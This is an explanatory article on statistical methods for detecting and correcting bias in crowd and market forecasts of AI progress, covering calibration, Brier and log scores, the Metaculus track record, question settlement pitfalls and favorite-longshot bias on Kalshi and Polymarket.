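# Systematic biases in crowd forecasts of AI capabilities and risk: how to detect and correct them

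## What a crowd forecast is and how to tell bias from bad luck

A crowd forecast is a probability, a number or a date that comes from combining the judgments of many people. They can trade contracts on an event, with the price serving as the forecast, or they can each state a figure, and an organizer publishes the median or the mean. As early as 1988, a computer network at the University of Iowa hosted a small market on the US presidential election, and its prices came closer to the final vote shares than the opinion polls did, according to *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026).

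People now also make crowd forecasts about artificial intelligence. The questions range from which company's model will top a coding test in December to when machines will outdo professionals at almost all desk work and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Anyone who plans around these forecasts has to ask whether they are biased, meaning that they repeatedly err in the same direction. For example, forecasters might regularly expect AI to advance more slowly than it does, or overestimate the probability of unlikely events. A reader who knows the direction and size of a bias can correct for it.

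Checking for bias takes outcomes, and here AI forecasts are awkward. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the main weaknesses of the field. Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 yet. The usable evidence comes from shorter questions that have reached settlement, the decision on how a question turned out. (Most platforms call this step "resolution", a word that has a different meaning in statistics and keeps that meaning here.)

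### Where the numbers come from

Kalshi and Polymarket are large real-money prediction markets. They list contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so people read a price of 37 cents as a 37% chance. Traders set the price by posting offers and accepting each other's. A trader who thinks the true chance is higher than the price buys, which pushes the price up, and one who thinks it is lower sells, which pushes it down. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price, so if those are 34 and 40 cents, the site shows 37%.

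Traders who buy at prices below the true chance earn money over time. Opinions are weighted by the money behind them, so one rich trader with a firm view can outweigh a hundred cautious ones. The crowd behind a price can also be small. Bürgi and colleagues studied Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. Even after they excluded contracts that drew less than $1,000, the median contract attracted only $8,982 in stakes.

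Two crowds can differ widely, as they did over a Kalshi contract on AI. The contract pays out on the company whose model leads the coding table of LiveBench, a public benchmark, on the morning of December 31, 2026. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), traders in August were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median probability of 35.0% and put OpenAI slightly ahead at 36.7%.

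Metaculus is a forecasting platform, so participants enter probabilities instead of trading. The site publishes a median that gives recent entries more weight. One extreme entry hardly moves the median, but a withdrawal can move it even when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community figure is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, it falls to 50%. Entries stay in force until participants change or withdraw them, so the median can include stale forecasts. The site also hides the community figure for a while after a question opens so that the earliest entries do not influence later ones, a period of independence that traders on an exchange do not have.

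Metaculus awards points under what statisticians call a "proper" rule, meaning that forecasters get the best average score by stating their real beliefs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to show how a different rule could reward exaggeration. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%. If a forecaster's score were simply the probability he or she had given to whatever happened, a person who said 5% would average 0.80 and a person who said 17% only 0.72. Metaculus uses the logarithm of that probability instead, so the 17% forecast averages −0.45 and the 5% forecast −0.54, and the honest forecast scores better.

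Tournaments give a group of forecasters a fixed list of questions and rank the forecasters. In Metaculus tournaments, a forecaster's share of the prize money depends on the square of their total score relative to the other participants, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Other tournaments rely on people chosen for their record. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 forecasters, including domain experts and superforecasters, over four months. Superforecasters have unusually accurate records on short-range questions. Most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The questions in that tournament were geopolitical, and skill at them may or may not carry over to AI.

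Choosing good forecasters seems to matter more than choosing between a prediction market and an averaged poll. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared the two methods and found that they were equally good at identifying elite forecasters, and that using those forecasters was an advantage in both.

Expert panels choose their members differently. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly surveys, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The organizers looked for people whom policymakers would be inclined to consult, which is evidence of standing but little evidence of past accuracy. They report the median answer for most questions, but use the mean when panelists divide 100% among several scenarios, because the medians may not add up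 to 100%.

Panelists are probably rewarded mostly by careful thought for its own sake, and they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. But a median forecast gives careful and careless answers equal weight, and forecasts about 2040 can't be scored for years. The median can also hide wide disagreement. Asked what share of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from AI-discovered drugs, the top quarter of the panel answered more than half and the bottom quarter less than 10%. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

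### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance will happen. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless.

Suppose Ann and Ben each forecast the same 100 events, 10 of which happen. Ann knows the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past, and gives every event a 10% chance. Ben gives 20 of the events a 40% chance, and 8 of them happen. He gives the other 80 a 2.5% chance, and 2 of them happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, because events happened as often as they predicted. But Ben's forecasts are more useful because he also has resolution, which Ann lacks. Resolution is the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

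The Brier score captures both qualities in one figure. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Ann misses by 0.9 on ten questions and by 0.1 on ninety:

(10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.09

Ben's 20 bolder forecasts contribute 8 × 0.36 + 12 × 0.16 = 4.80 to the total. His other 80 contribute 2 × 0.9506 + 78 × 0.0006 = 1.95. The total is 6.75, and dividing it by his 100 forecasts gives a score of 0.0675.

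The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split such a score into parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) includes a short derivation. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability p, and let q be the fraction of events in a group that came true. Within the group the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and a little algebra turns this into (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the squared gap between what the forecaster stated and what happened. The second is the scatter that remains even when the stated figure is exactly right. Now let w be each group's share of all the questions and b the overall fraction that came true. Adding up the groups gives

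Brier = sum of w(p − q)² − sum of w(q − b)² + b(1 − b)

or, in words, calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. (Many papers call the calibration error "reliability", confusingly, since a high value is bad.) Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It equals the score of someone who states the overall frequency every time, which is exactly what Ann did. A forecaster improves on that only if resolution exceeds calibration error, a condition that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses to define a useful forecast.

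A third forecaster, Carla, ranks the questions in the same order as Ben but overstates every probability. She says 60% where he says 40%, and 10% where he says 2.5%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 10% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Ben: 40% on 20, 2.5% on 80 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| Carla: 60% on 20, 10% on 80 | 0.0125 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

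Carla is badly calibrated but still beats Ann. A reader who knows Carla's habit can also correct her forecasts by reading her 60% as 40% and her 10% as 2.5%, which makes them as good as Ben's. Correcting for bias removes calibration error but cannot add resolution, so it cannot do as much for Ann, who gives the same answer to every question.

Uncertainty is a property of the questions, so a Brier score means little without the base rate. For questions that settled in 2021, Metaculus reported a score of 0.108 for its community median. If half of those events had happened, the uncertainty would have been 0.25 and 0.108 would be impressive. If a tenth had happened, the uncertainty would have been 0.09, and the crowd would have done worse than Ann. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* similarly notes that a perfect record of predicting sunrises is unimpressive. Brier scores are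 mainly useful for comparing forecasters who answered the same questions.

### Log-odds

Percentage points understate differences between small probabilities. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the expected number of disasters, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes it, yet both are increases of one point. Forecasters therefore often work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale 50% is 0, 10% is −2.20, 2% is −3.89 and 1% is −4.60. The step from 1% to 2% is 0.70, more than seventeen times the step from 50% to 51%, which is 0.04.

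The log-odds scale is symmetric around 50%, so a move from 20 to 30 cents is the same size as a move from 70 to 80. Both are 0.54, because when Yes goes from 70 to 80, No goes from 30 to 20. Kalshi's *How to read probabilities* tells traders that the move from 20 to 30 is a much larger shift in risk, perhaps referring to the buyer's percentage gain, which does differ.

The Brier score barely penalizes errors in very low probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, she is wrong by a factor of ten, but her score worsens by less than 0.0001 on average. Disagreements about AI catastrophes are often about factors of this size, so a good Brier score is almost no evidence that a forecaster's probabilities for them are accurate. A logarithmic score penalizes such errors more heavily. By Metaculus' figures, a forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points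 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong.

Log-odds also let us distinguish two kinds of miscalibration. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) fits a line relating the log-odds of market prices to outcomes. The intercept measures a general lean toward Yes or No. The slope, called the calibration slope, measures whether prices are too close to 50% or too far from it.

### One miss and many

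In the LiveBench contract, Kalshi traders put Anthropic near 60%, which left about 40% for everyone else. If OpenAI leads the table on December 31, that result would be unsurprising, and it would give almost no evidence about whether the traders overrate Anthropic or whether the panel of eight is the better guide. The same problem applies to less likely events. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events will see at least one of them happen about two times in three. Metaculus warns its users that scores on individual questions are not very informative.

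Bias would show up as errors in one direction over many questions. To check for a lean about AI progress, one can reverse questions where necessary so that Yes always means faster progress, then compare the sum of the probabilities with the number of Yes outcomes. Carla's probabilities add up to 20, and 10 events happened. Whether luck is a plausible explanation for such a gap depends on its size and the number of questions. Suppose a crowd gives 10% to each of 100 unrelated questions. The expected number of events is 10, with a standard deviation of 3. Luck alone produces 12 or more events about 30% of the time, so 12 is little evidence of bias, but it produces 20 or more only about once in 500 tries. With ten questions the test is much weaker, because luck produces at least triple the expected number of events, three or more, about 7% of the time.

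All of this assumes that the questions are unrelated, which is usually false for AI. Twenty questions may be about whether various models will pass various tests by December, and one new training method may make all twenty resolve Yes, which is closer to one surprise than to twenty. If every pair among the 100 questions has a correlation of just 0.2, the standard deviation of the count rises from 3 to nearly 14, so 20 events instead of 10 is no longer unusual. The hundred questions then carry about as much information as five unrelated ones. Metaculus tournament organizers make some allowance for this by adjusting the weight of questions that overlap heavily with others.

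Convincing evidence of bias therefore has to come from questions whose outcomes do not share a cause, which means covering different years and different subjects, such as test scores, investment and everyday use. It also helps to fix the list of questions before looking at the answers, because a person who goes looking for embarrassing forecasts will find them in either direction.

Adding more people to the crowd does not remove a shared bias either. Averaging works because individual errors cancel, but Metaculus notes that this holds only "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". A bias that most members share shifts the median, whether the crowd has fifty members or five thousand. For the same reason, agreement between crowds is weak evidence that they are right. Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters largely agree about AI, but this could be because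 both groups are right or because both read the same articles and made the same mistake.

### The biases to look for

Four biases are the main ones to check for. Favorite-longshot bias, familiar from horse racing, is the tendency for bets on unlikely outcomes to be overpriced and bets on likely ones to be underpriced. Overreaction and underreaction occur when forecasters change their forecasts too much or too little after striking news. Poor resolution on rare events means that forecasters give similarly low probabilities to the unlikely events that happen and to those that don't. Directional error is a tendency to expect AI progress to be consistently slower, or consistently faster, than it turns out to be.

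Corrections for different biases can conflict. Suppose a prediction market gives some new AI capability a 5% chance. Correcting for favorite-longshot bias would lower that estimate, while correcting for forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI capabilities would raise it. There may be good evidence for both corrections, and whether the final figure should be above or below 5% depends on how large each bias is for questions of that kind.

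## Check how the question is worded and settled

Whether to raise or lower a 5% forecast depends partly on what the question is about. In the same year, a crowd can underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate the chance of newsworthy AI events. The fullest evidence comes from three analyses of Metaculus's AI questions, done between 2021 and 2023. Those questions settled before most of today's AI systems existed, so the results show which errors to look for, but the size of the errors may have changed since.

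### The record on Metaculus

In July 2021 a volunteer analyst reviewed all 259 questions Metaculus had filed under AI. Forecasts made just before a question is settled are often easy, so the analyst used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life.

Of the settled questions, 41 asked whether some development would happen by a given date, usually within a few months. The crowd's probabilities averaged 43%, which implied 17.5 events, but 11 happened (27%). If the questions were unrelated, luck would produce 11 or fewer events only about 2.5% of the time. But AI questions tend to share causes, and if every pair had a correlation of just 0.1, a shortfall of 6.5 events would not be unusual. The analyst considered this weak evidence that the crowd expected too many events.

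The Brier score did not reveal the problem. The crowd scored 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected if its probabilities were right. A biased forecast can even score better than its own probabilities imply. If the crowd says 45% and the true chance is 25%, its forecast implies a Brier score of 0.2475 but averages 0.2275 (lower is better). Comparing the sum of the probabilities with the number of events that happened reveals the bias.

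The analyst also looked at 16 settled numeric questions related to the pace of AI. Eight outcomes were faster than the crowd expected and eight were slower, so the crowd's errors did not lean either way. But the crowd was overconfident. Its middle 50% range should have contained about eight of the outcomes and contained only two. If the questions were unrelated, a result that poor would happen by chance about once in 480 tries. Both outcomes inside the range were counts of research papers published in a year, which forecasters can predict fairly well by extending a trend.

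Metaculus did the second analysis itself in 2023, after a critic described its AI forecasts as close to chance. The staff scored all the settled AI questions they could find, 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 with a number or date as the answer. On the yes-or-no questions, the community median had a Brier score of 0.207, which Metaculus compared with the 0.25 a person gets by always answering 50%.

That comparison is generous to the crowd. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus settle Yes, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). Someone who knew only this and forecast 30% every time would score 0.21. If the AI questions were typical, the crowd's score of 0.207 barely beat that. But when Metaculus ran a simulation in which the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the crowd still scored worse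 than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. Sixty-four questions were therefore too few to show whether the crowd was well calibrated.

Metaculus scored the 88 numeric and date questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which treats each forecast as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts (will the figure be at most 10, at most 11, and so on) and averages their Brier scores. The crowd scored 0.096, while spreading probability evenly over the whole range would have scored 0.172. That is an improvement of 44%, compared with 17% on the yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus concluded that its forecasters were better at numeric and date questions. That may be true, but an even spread is easy to beat when the question's author has chosen a wide range, because much of the range is then implausible from the start.

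Metaculus also tested a second formula, since retired, that gave more weight to forecasters with good records and made the combined forecast more confident. It improved the yes-or-no score to 0.182 but slightly worsened the numeric score, to 0.103. A co-author later explained that the crowd was already overconfident on the numeric questions it forecast worst, and the formula increased that overconfidence. This fits the narrow ranges that the 2021 analyst found, but the two sets of questions overlap, so they are not independent evidence. The review did not test whether the crowd expected AI to move too fast or too slowly.

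Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked up where the true value fell in the crowd's distribution for each of the 69 questions, out of 111, that had settled by June 2023. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned the tournament in 2019, with prize money. If a crowd is unbiased and its ranges have the right width, a tenth of the true values should fall below its 10th percentile, half below its 50th, and so on. Taken together, the forecasts on the 69 questions passed this test.

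The direction of the errors varied by subject. Benchmark scores came out higher than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of papers came out lower. Economic figures, such as the market value of technology companies, came out slightly lower, but chance could explain the difference. Benchmark forecasts needed raising and forecasts of paper counts needed lowering, but the errors cancelled out in the total, so anyone who checked only the total would have concluded that the forecasts needed no correction.

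Prieto was rightly wary of reading this as a sign that AI improves quickly on tests while the rest of the world lags behind. Some of the computing questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and a six-month count of papers may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth. Demand from cryptocurrency miners also temporarily raised the price of graphics chips, which spoiled forecasts of computing power per dollar. The benchmark result is easier to interpret. Still, most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and forecasters may have since learned from their mistakes.

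Prieto found no sign, either overall or within subjects, that accuracy depended on the horizon, defined here as the time between a question's closing and its settlement. But Prieto compared horizons of under a year with horizons of about two years, so the result is little help with a forecast for 2040.

The tournament crowd was not very accurate. Its average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly scores zero. The crowd's ranges also seem to have been too narrow. When the true value was below the crowd's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th. If the ranges had been the right width, it would have been between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

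A smaller set of questions from 2019 and 2020 suggests underconfidence instead. Prieto found no lean in either direction among its 34 settled questions. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, his estimate corresponds to a calibration slope of about 2, meaning the probabilities were too close to 50%, but the uncertainty range runs from 1, which is perfect, to almost 7. The same platform's AI forecasts may therefore have been underconfident about events and overconfident about numbers, in which case a single adjustment for confidence would have been wrong for one of them.

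Nobody appears to have published a similar score for all of Metaculus' AI questions since 2023. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives the Metaculus community a Brier score of 0.084 on 568 settled yes-or-no questions, far better than the 0.207 on AI. However, the questions differ, and the forecasts may have been taken at different times, so the gap is only a rough sign that AI questions are harder. Sarma and colleagues consider forecasting platforms well calibrated on short, precise questions but say it is unclear whether this also holds for questions about artificial general intelligence. The best recent scores come from a smaller source, the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes.

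### Why "by this date" questions attract high forecasts

People write questions about events that would be interesting if they happened, such as a laboratory announcing a breakthrough within three months. Most such events don't happen by the given date, so forecasters who start from 50% and adjust for how plausible the event sounds will give probabilities that are too high.

The 30% figure is probably not specific to Metaculus' users. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions from news articles and company reports, and 29.1% of them settled Yes. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a yes-or-no question can reasonably start near 30%. Few of those questions were about technology, though. For a question about whether the top score on a test will rise by a few points by December, the history of that test is a better starting point.

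Searching the news for precedents can make the problem worse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the news rarely reports when something unsurprisingly fails to happen. A search for past breakthroughs will therefore turn up plenty of them, but few of the quarters in which nothing happened. Traders on exchanges add to the problem by habitually buying too many Yes contracts.

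The second reason is that the criteria usually demand more than the headline. Suppose an AI system has a 60% chance of being good enough by December to pass some test. Someone also has to run the test in time, which is 80% likely if the system exists, and the organization named in the question has to publish the result in time, which is 85% likely after that. The chance of a Yes is

0.60 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.41

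A forecaster who answers the headline will say 60%, and one who answers the question will say 41%.

On one question in the 2021 analysis, performance did not improve as much as the crowd expected, apparently because nobody had tried. Another question required a journal submission, but researchers who had met the technical requirements had not made one. Metaculus acknowledges that a high burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve No.

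In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil separates ambiguous questions, which people can reasonably read in more than one way, from misaligned ones, which are clear but miss what the person asking cares about. His example of a misaligned question is a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract settled No because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give any.

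The same could happen with one of the best-known AI questions, which asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. Among other things, the system must pass a kind of Turing test by being mistaken for a human in conversation. A company that could easily build a system to pass may see no reason to do so. In June 2026, the question was still open on Metaculus, where about 1,700 people had forecast on it and the median was June 2028. Part of that wait may be the time until someone decides to attempt the test.

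So a No on a strict question is weak evidence that AI progressed slowly. The shortfall in the 2021 analysis, 11 events against 17.5 expected, probably arose because forecasters somewhat overestimated AI and gave too little weight to the resolution criteria, but nobody has measured how much each error contributed. Both errors are reasons to lower the probability that a question will settle Yes, but only the first is a reason to lower expectations of what AI will be able to do.

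### Questions that are still open

A track record contains only settled questions. Questions about when something will happen settle when it happens, so those where it happened early enter the record first. Statisticians call such data censored.

Suppose a crowd forecasts 100 AI milestones at the start of 2026 and considers each one equally likely to arrive in any year from 2026 through 2035. Its median forecast for each is the end of 2030. Suppose also that the crowd is exactly right, so ten milestones arrive each year. At the end of 2028, an analyst collects the 30 settled questions. All 30 milestones arrived before the crowd's median, by an average of three and a half years. Judging from these 30 alone, the analyst wrongly concludes that the crowd badly underestimates AI progress.

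The fix is to include the open questions and compare how many events the crowd expected by now with how many happened. The crowd gave each of the 100 milestones a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, so it expected 30, and 30 arrived. If only 20 had arrived, the crowd would have expected progress too soon, even though all 20 settled questions would still have looked early.

The 2021 analyst had this problem with the 41 Metaculus questions that asked for a date rather than a yes or no. Seven had settled, and in six of them the event came earlier than the crowd's median date. The analyst then checked what probability the crowd had given, for each of the 41, to the event having happened by the time of the analysis.

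| Crowd's probability that the event would have happened by July 2021 | Questions | Events that had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |

In the bottom three rows, the crowd expected at least 5.75 events, counting each question at the lowest probability in its band, but only four had happened. What had looked like evidence that the crowd was too slow became a slight hint that it was too fast. The numbers are tiny, and comments on one open question suggested that it should already have settled Yes, so the table is better evidence about the method than about the crowd.

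Yes-or-no questions with distant deadlines have the same defect. A question about whether something will happen by the end of 2030 can settle Yes in any year until then, but it usually can't settle No until 2030 is over. In the example above, suppose the crowd gives each of the 100 milestones a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030. At the end of 2028, 30 questions have settled, all of them Yes, so events given a 50% chance seem to happen every time.

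Some questions are skewed toward No instead. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a collection of questions settled by 2025 could include this one only if the answer was No. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset used to test AI forecasters had settled early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew they had settled by the cutoff.

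Their remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of scoring. This is also a good rule for anyone reading a track record. But it discards questions, and there are few about AI to begin with, so for questions about dates, comparing expected and actual counts is often more practical. Questions that ask for a figure on a fixed day, such as the best score on December 31, mostly avoid the problem because they settle that day whatever the figure is.

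Questions can also be missing from the record because nobody settles them after the deadline. In 2021, one person who had written many overdue AI questions on Metaculus intended to settle up to 40 of them within weeks, but had not done so eighteen months later. Little prompts anyone to close a question when nothing newsworthy has happened, so a backlog like this may well contain a disproportionate share of questions whose answer is No.

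Other questions never get a scored answer. Metaculus settles a question as "Ambiguous" if it is unclear what happened and as "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question is flawed. Bosse and colleagues put the historical rate of annulment at about 8%. In AI, the questions lost this way may not be random. Owners have less reason to maintain a benchmark once models score almost perfectly on it, and the questions lost as a result are ones where progress was fast.

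### A checklist for reading a question

Before correcting a published number for any bias, a reader should find the answers to five questions.

1. What exactly has to happen? On Metaculus only the settlement criteria count. The background text does not, and the headline may claim more or less than the criteria do, although Metaculus' *Question Checklist* tells authors to avoid this. Polymarket's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* requires 90% on the "FrontierMath Exam". FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems in several tiers of difficulty, and the contract does not name a tier. A trader who has the easier tiers in mind and one who has the hardest in mind are forecasting different events.

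2. Who decides? Metaculus' *Question Writing* reserves the decision for the site's administrators. The policy is to reject questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes, unless the question is important, which favors things that are easy to look up, such as test scores. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how the exchanges do it. At Kalshi a staff member decides. Polymarket leaves disputes to a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings. The two can disagree: the law firm Steptoe, in *It's Not on the House*, discusses a case in which they settled contracts on the same event differently. A gap between their prices may therefore reflect different judges as well as different opinions about the world.

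3. What has to happen before the deadline, the event or the announcement? In May 2026 the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, sold 32 bitcoins. It disclosed the sale on June 1. A Polymarket contract asked whether it would sell any by May 31. According to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026), the contract was trading at 12 cents for Yes while the dispute awaited a vote. Hardly anyone doubted the sale itself by then, so the price was a forecast of how the voters would read the rules. AI companies often finish a model weeks before they announce it, and outside testers publish scores later still.

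4. What starting value did forecasters see? If a question says that the best score so far is 40% and the best score is really 55%, a crowd that expects a gain of 10 points will say 50% and look pessimistic about AI. The AI Digest survey for 2025 had a problem of this kind with an outdated revenue figure, besides a question that its organizers withdrew. For numeric questions it is also worth checking the range on offer. Some Metaculus questions have closed bounds, which stop forecasters from putting any probability outside the range, so the crowd cannot express the belief that progress will exceed it.

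5. What happens if the measure disappears? Metaculus looks for an equivalent source unless the question says otherwise. On Polymarket it depends on the contract, even for contracts that use the same measure. Two of them rely on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes. Under the rules of Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, another source replaces the leaderboard if it shuts down for good. Under those of Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, the contract settles No. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of reaching the required score if the leaderboard survives, and there is a 5% chance that the leaderboard shuts down first. The contract is then worth 0.95 × 90, or 85.5 cents. A reader who took that price as a forecast of AI progress would be 4.5 points too low. For a score that models have only a 4% chance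 of reaching, the same clause takes off just 0.2 points.

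## Turn a market price into a probability

Once a reader knows what a contract pays out on, they can reasonably start by reading each cent of its price as one percentage point of probability. But if prediction markets share the favorite-longshot bias of racetrack betting, 5-cent contracts pay out less than 5% of the time and 95-cent contracts more than 95% of the time.

The choice of starting price also matters. Kalshi's site shows the price of the last trade. Bürgi and colleagues give an example from May 2025, when the site listed a contract on US inflation at 28%. Buying Yes at that moment cost 32 cents and the best standing bid was 28, so the midpoint was 30. On a cheap contract, a gap like this can be larger than the correction for bias. If the best bid is 2 cents and the lowest asking price is 6, the last trade could have happened at either, so the midpoint of 4 is a better starting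 point.

### How large the bias is

Buyers of Kalshi contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, including fees, according to Bürgi and colleagues. Contracts above 50 cents earned small gains. The data end in April 2025, so these results are partly out of date.

The prices behind the 60% loss were only a few percentage points off. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its price is two points too high, but buyers lose 40% of their money on average. The other side of the bet costs 95 cents, wins 97% of the time and gains 2.1% on average.

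The study also fits a straight line to the gap, in percentage points, between prices and outcomes. On that line, Yes contracts at 5 cents won about 3.4% of the time and those at 95 cents about 96.5%. A line fitted only to the first four months of 2025 gives 3.3% and 95.1%. The study treats this as some evidence that the bias is weakening, but the change appears only in expensive Yes contracts. Cheap ones stayed about as overpriced as before, and four months of data are too few to be sure of a trend.

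In a larger and more recent study, *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if held until settlement. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent on them, but the loss was 6.3% when every contract counted equally. When related contracts were grouped into events, such as all the candidates in one election, and every event counted equally, these purchases gained 4.1%.

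The average return on longshots can change sign depending on whether contracts or events get equal weight, because some events list many contracts. Suppose one event has 30 contracts and ten other events have one each. Longshot buyers lose 34% on each contract in the large event and gain 10% on each of the others. The average over the 40 contracts is a loss of 23%, but the average over the 11 events is a gain of 6%. On Polymarket, events with more than 25 contracts made up under 1% of events but about 15% of contracts, and cheap contracts in them lost 34%. Giving each event equal weight raised the average return by 10.3 percentage points. Weighting events by the money spent on longshots then lowered it by 23.4 points, because the events that attracted the most money had worse returns.

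Which average to use depends on the purpose. For a reader with a single contract from a long list of candidates, the most relevant figure is how contracts of that kind have done. The average over contracts comes closer to this than the average over dollars, which a few heavily traded events can dominate. But the average over contracts is sensitive to which contracts are included. Among those scheduled to close at least 90 days before the data ended, cheap purchases gained 30.7% when each contract counted equally. The overall loss therefore depends on recent contracts, and the recent contracts that had settled by the end of March 2026 were disproportionately those that settle quickly.

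Percentage returns also exaggerate errors in probability. The cheap purchases on Polymarket cost 1.17 cents on average, so the 19.3% loss corresponds to an error of 0.23 percentage points. The average return can even be negative when prices are too low on average. Suppose one group of contracts costs 1 cent and never wins, and an equally large group costs 9 cents and wins 11% of the time. Buyers lose 100% on the first group and gain 22% on the second, for an average loss of 39%. Yet the contracts win 5.5% of the time at an average price of 5 cents, so the prices are slightly too low. With every contract counted equally, Polymarket's longshots had an average loss of 6.3%, although their prices were 0.24 points too low.

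The largest errors in percentage points were in the middle of the price range. Contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents won about six points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at 60 to 65 cents won about seven points more often. For most decisions, these errors matter more than pricing a contract at 1.17 cents instead of 0.94.

The results also vary by subject. The table gives the average return on purchases below 10 cents, with 95% intervals in brackets.

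| Polymarket category | Each contract counts equally | Each dollar counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All | −6.3% (−8.4 to −4.2) | −19.3% (−47.0 to +8.3) |
| Politics | −16.3% (−23.3 to −9.4) | −46.2% (−68.3 to −24.0) |
| Crypto | −14.8% (−17.8 to −11.9) | −12.6% (−19.8 to −5.4) |
| Sports | +2.4% (−0.9 to +5.8) | +18.1% (−74.7 to +110.9) |
| Tech | −20.7% (−35.7 to −5.6) | −18.9% (−42.3 to +4.5) |

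Tech, with 3,656 settled contracts, is the nearest large sample to AI contracts, though it mixes them with other technology contracts. Longshots clearly lost money when contracts are weighted equally. Weighting by dollars gives almost the same estimated loss, but the interval includes zero, so chance could explain it. Contracts priced at 90 cents or more gained about 0.8% under both weightings.

If the Tech loss were the same at every price below 10 cents, a 5-cent contract would have about a 4.0% chance of paying out (range 3.2% to 4.7%). Even this small correction may be too large for the cheapest contracts, because purchases below 5 cents across all of Polymarket lost only 0.5% when contracts were weighted equally, which is indistinguishable from zero.

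### Why longshots cost too much

Perhaps people overrate small chances. Bürgi and colleagues built a model of trading in which the average trader's belief lies part of the way from the true probability to 50%. The model matched the Kalshi data best when beliefs lay 6% to 12% of the way to 50%. If the shift is 9% of the way, the average trader thinks an event with a true chance of 5% has a chance of about 9%. Without this error, the model predicts that traders who post offers and wait will profit most on cheap contracts, but on Kalshi these traders lost money on such contracts.

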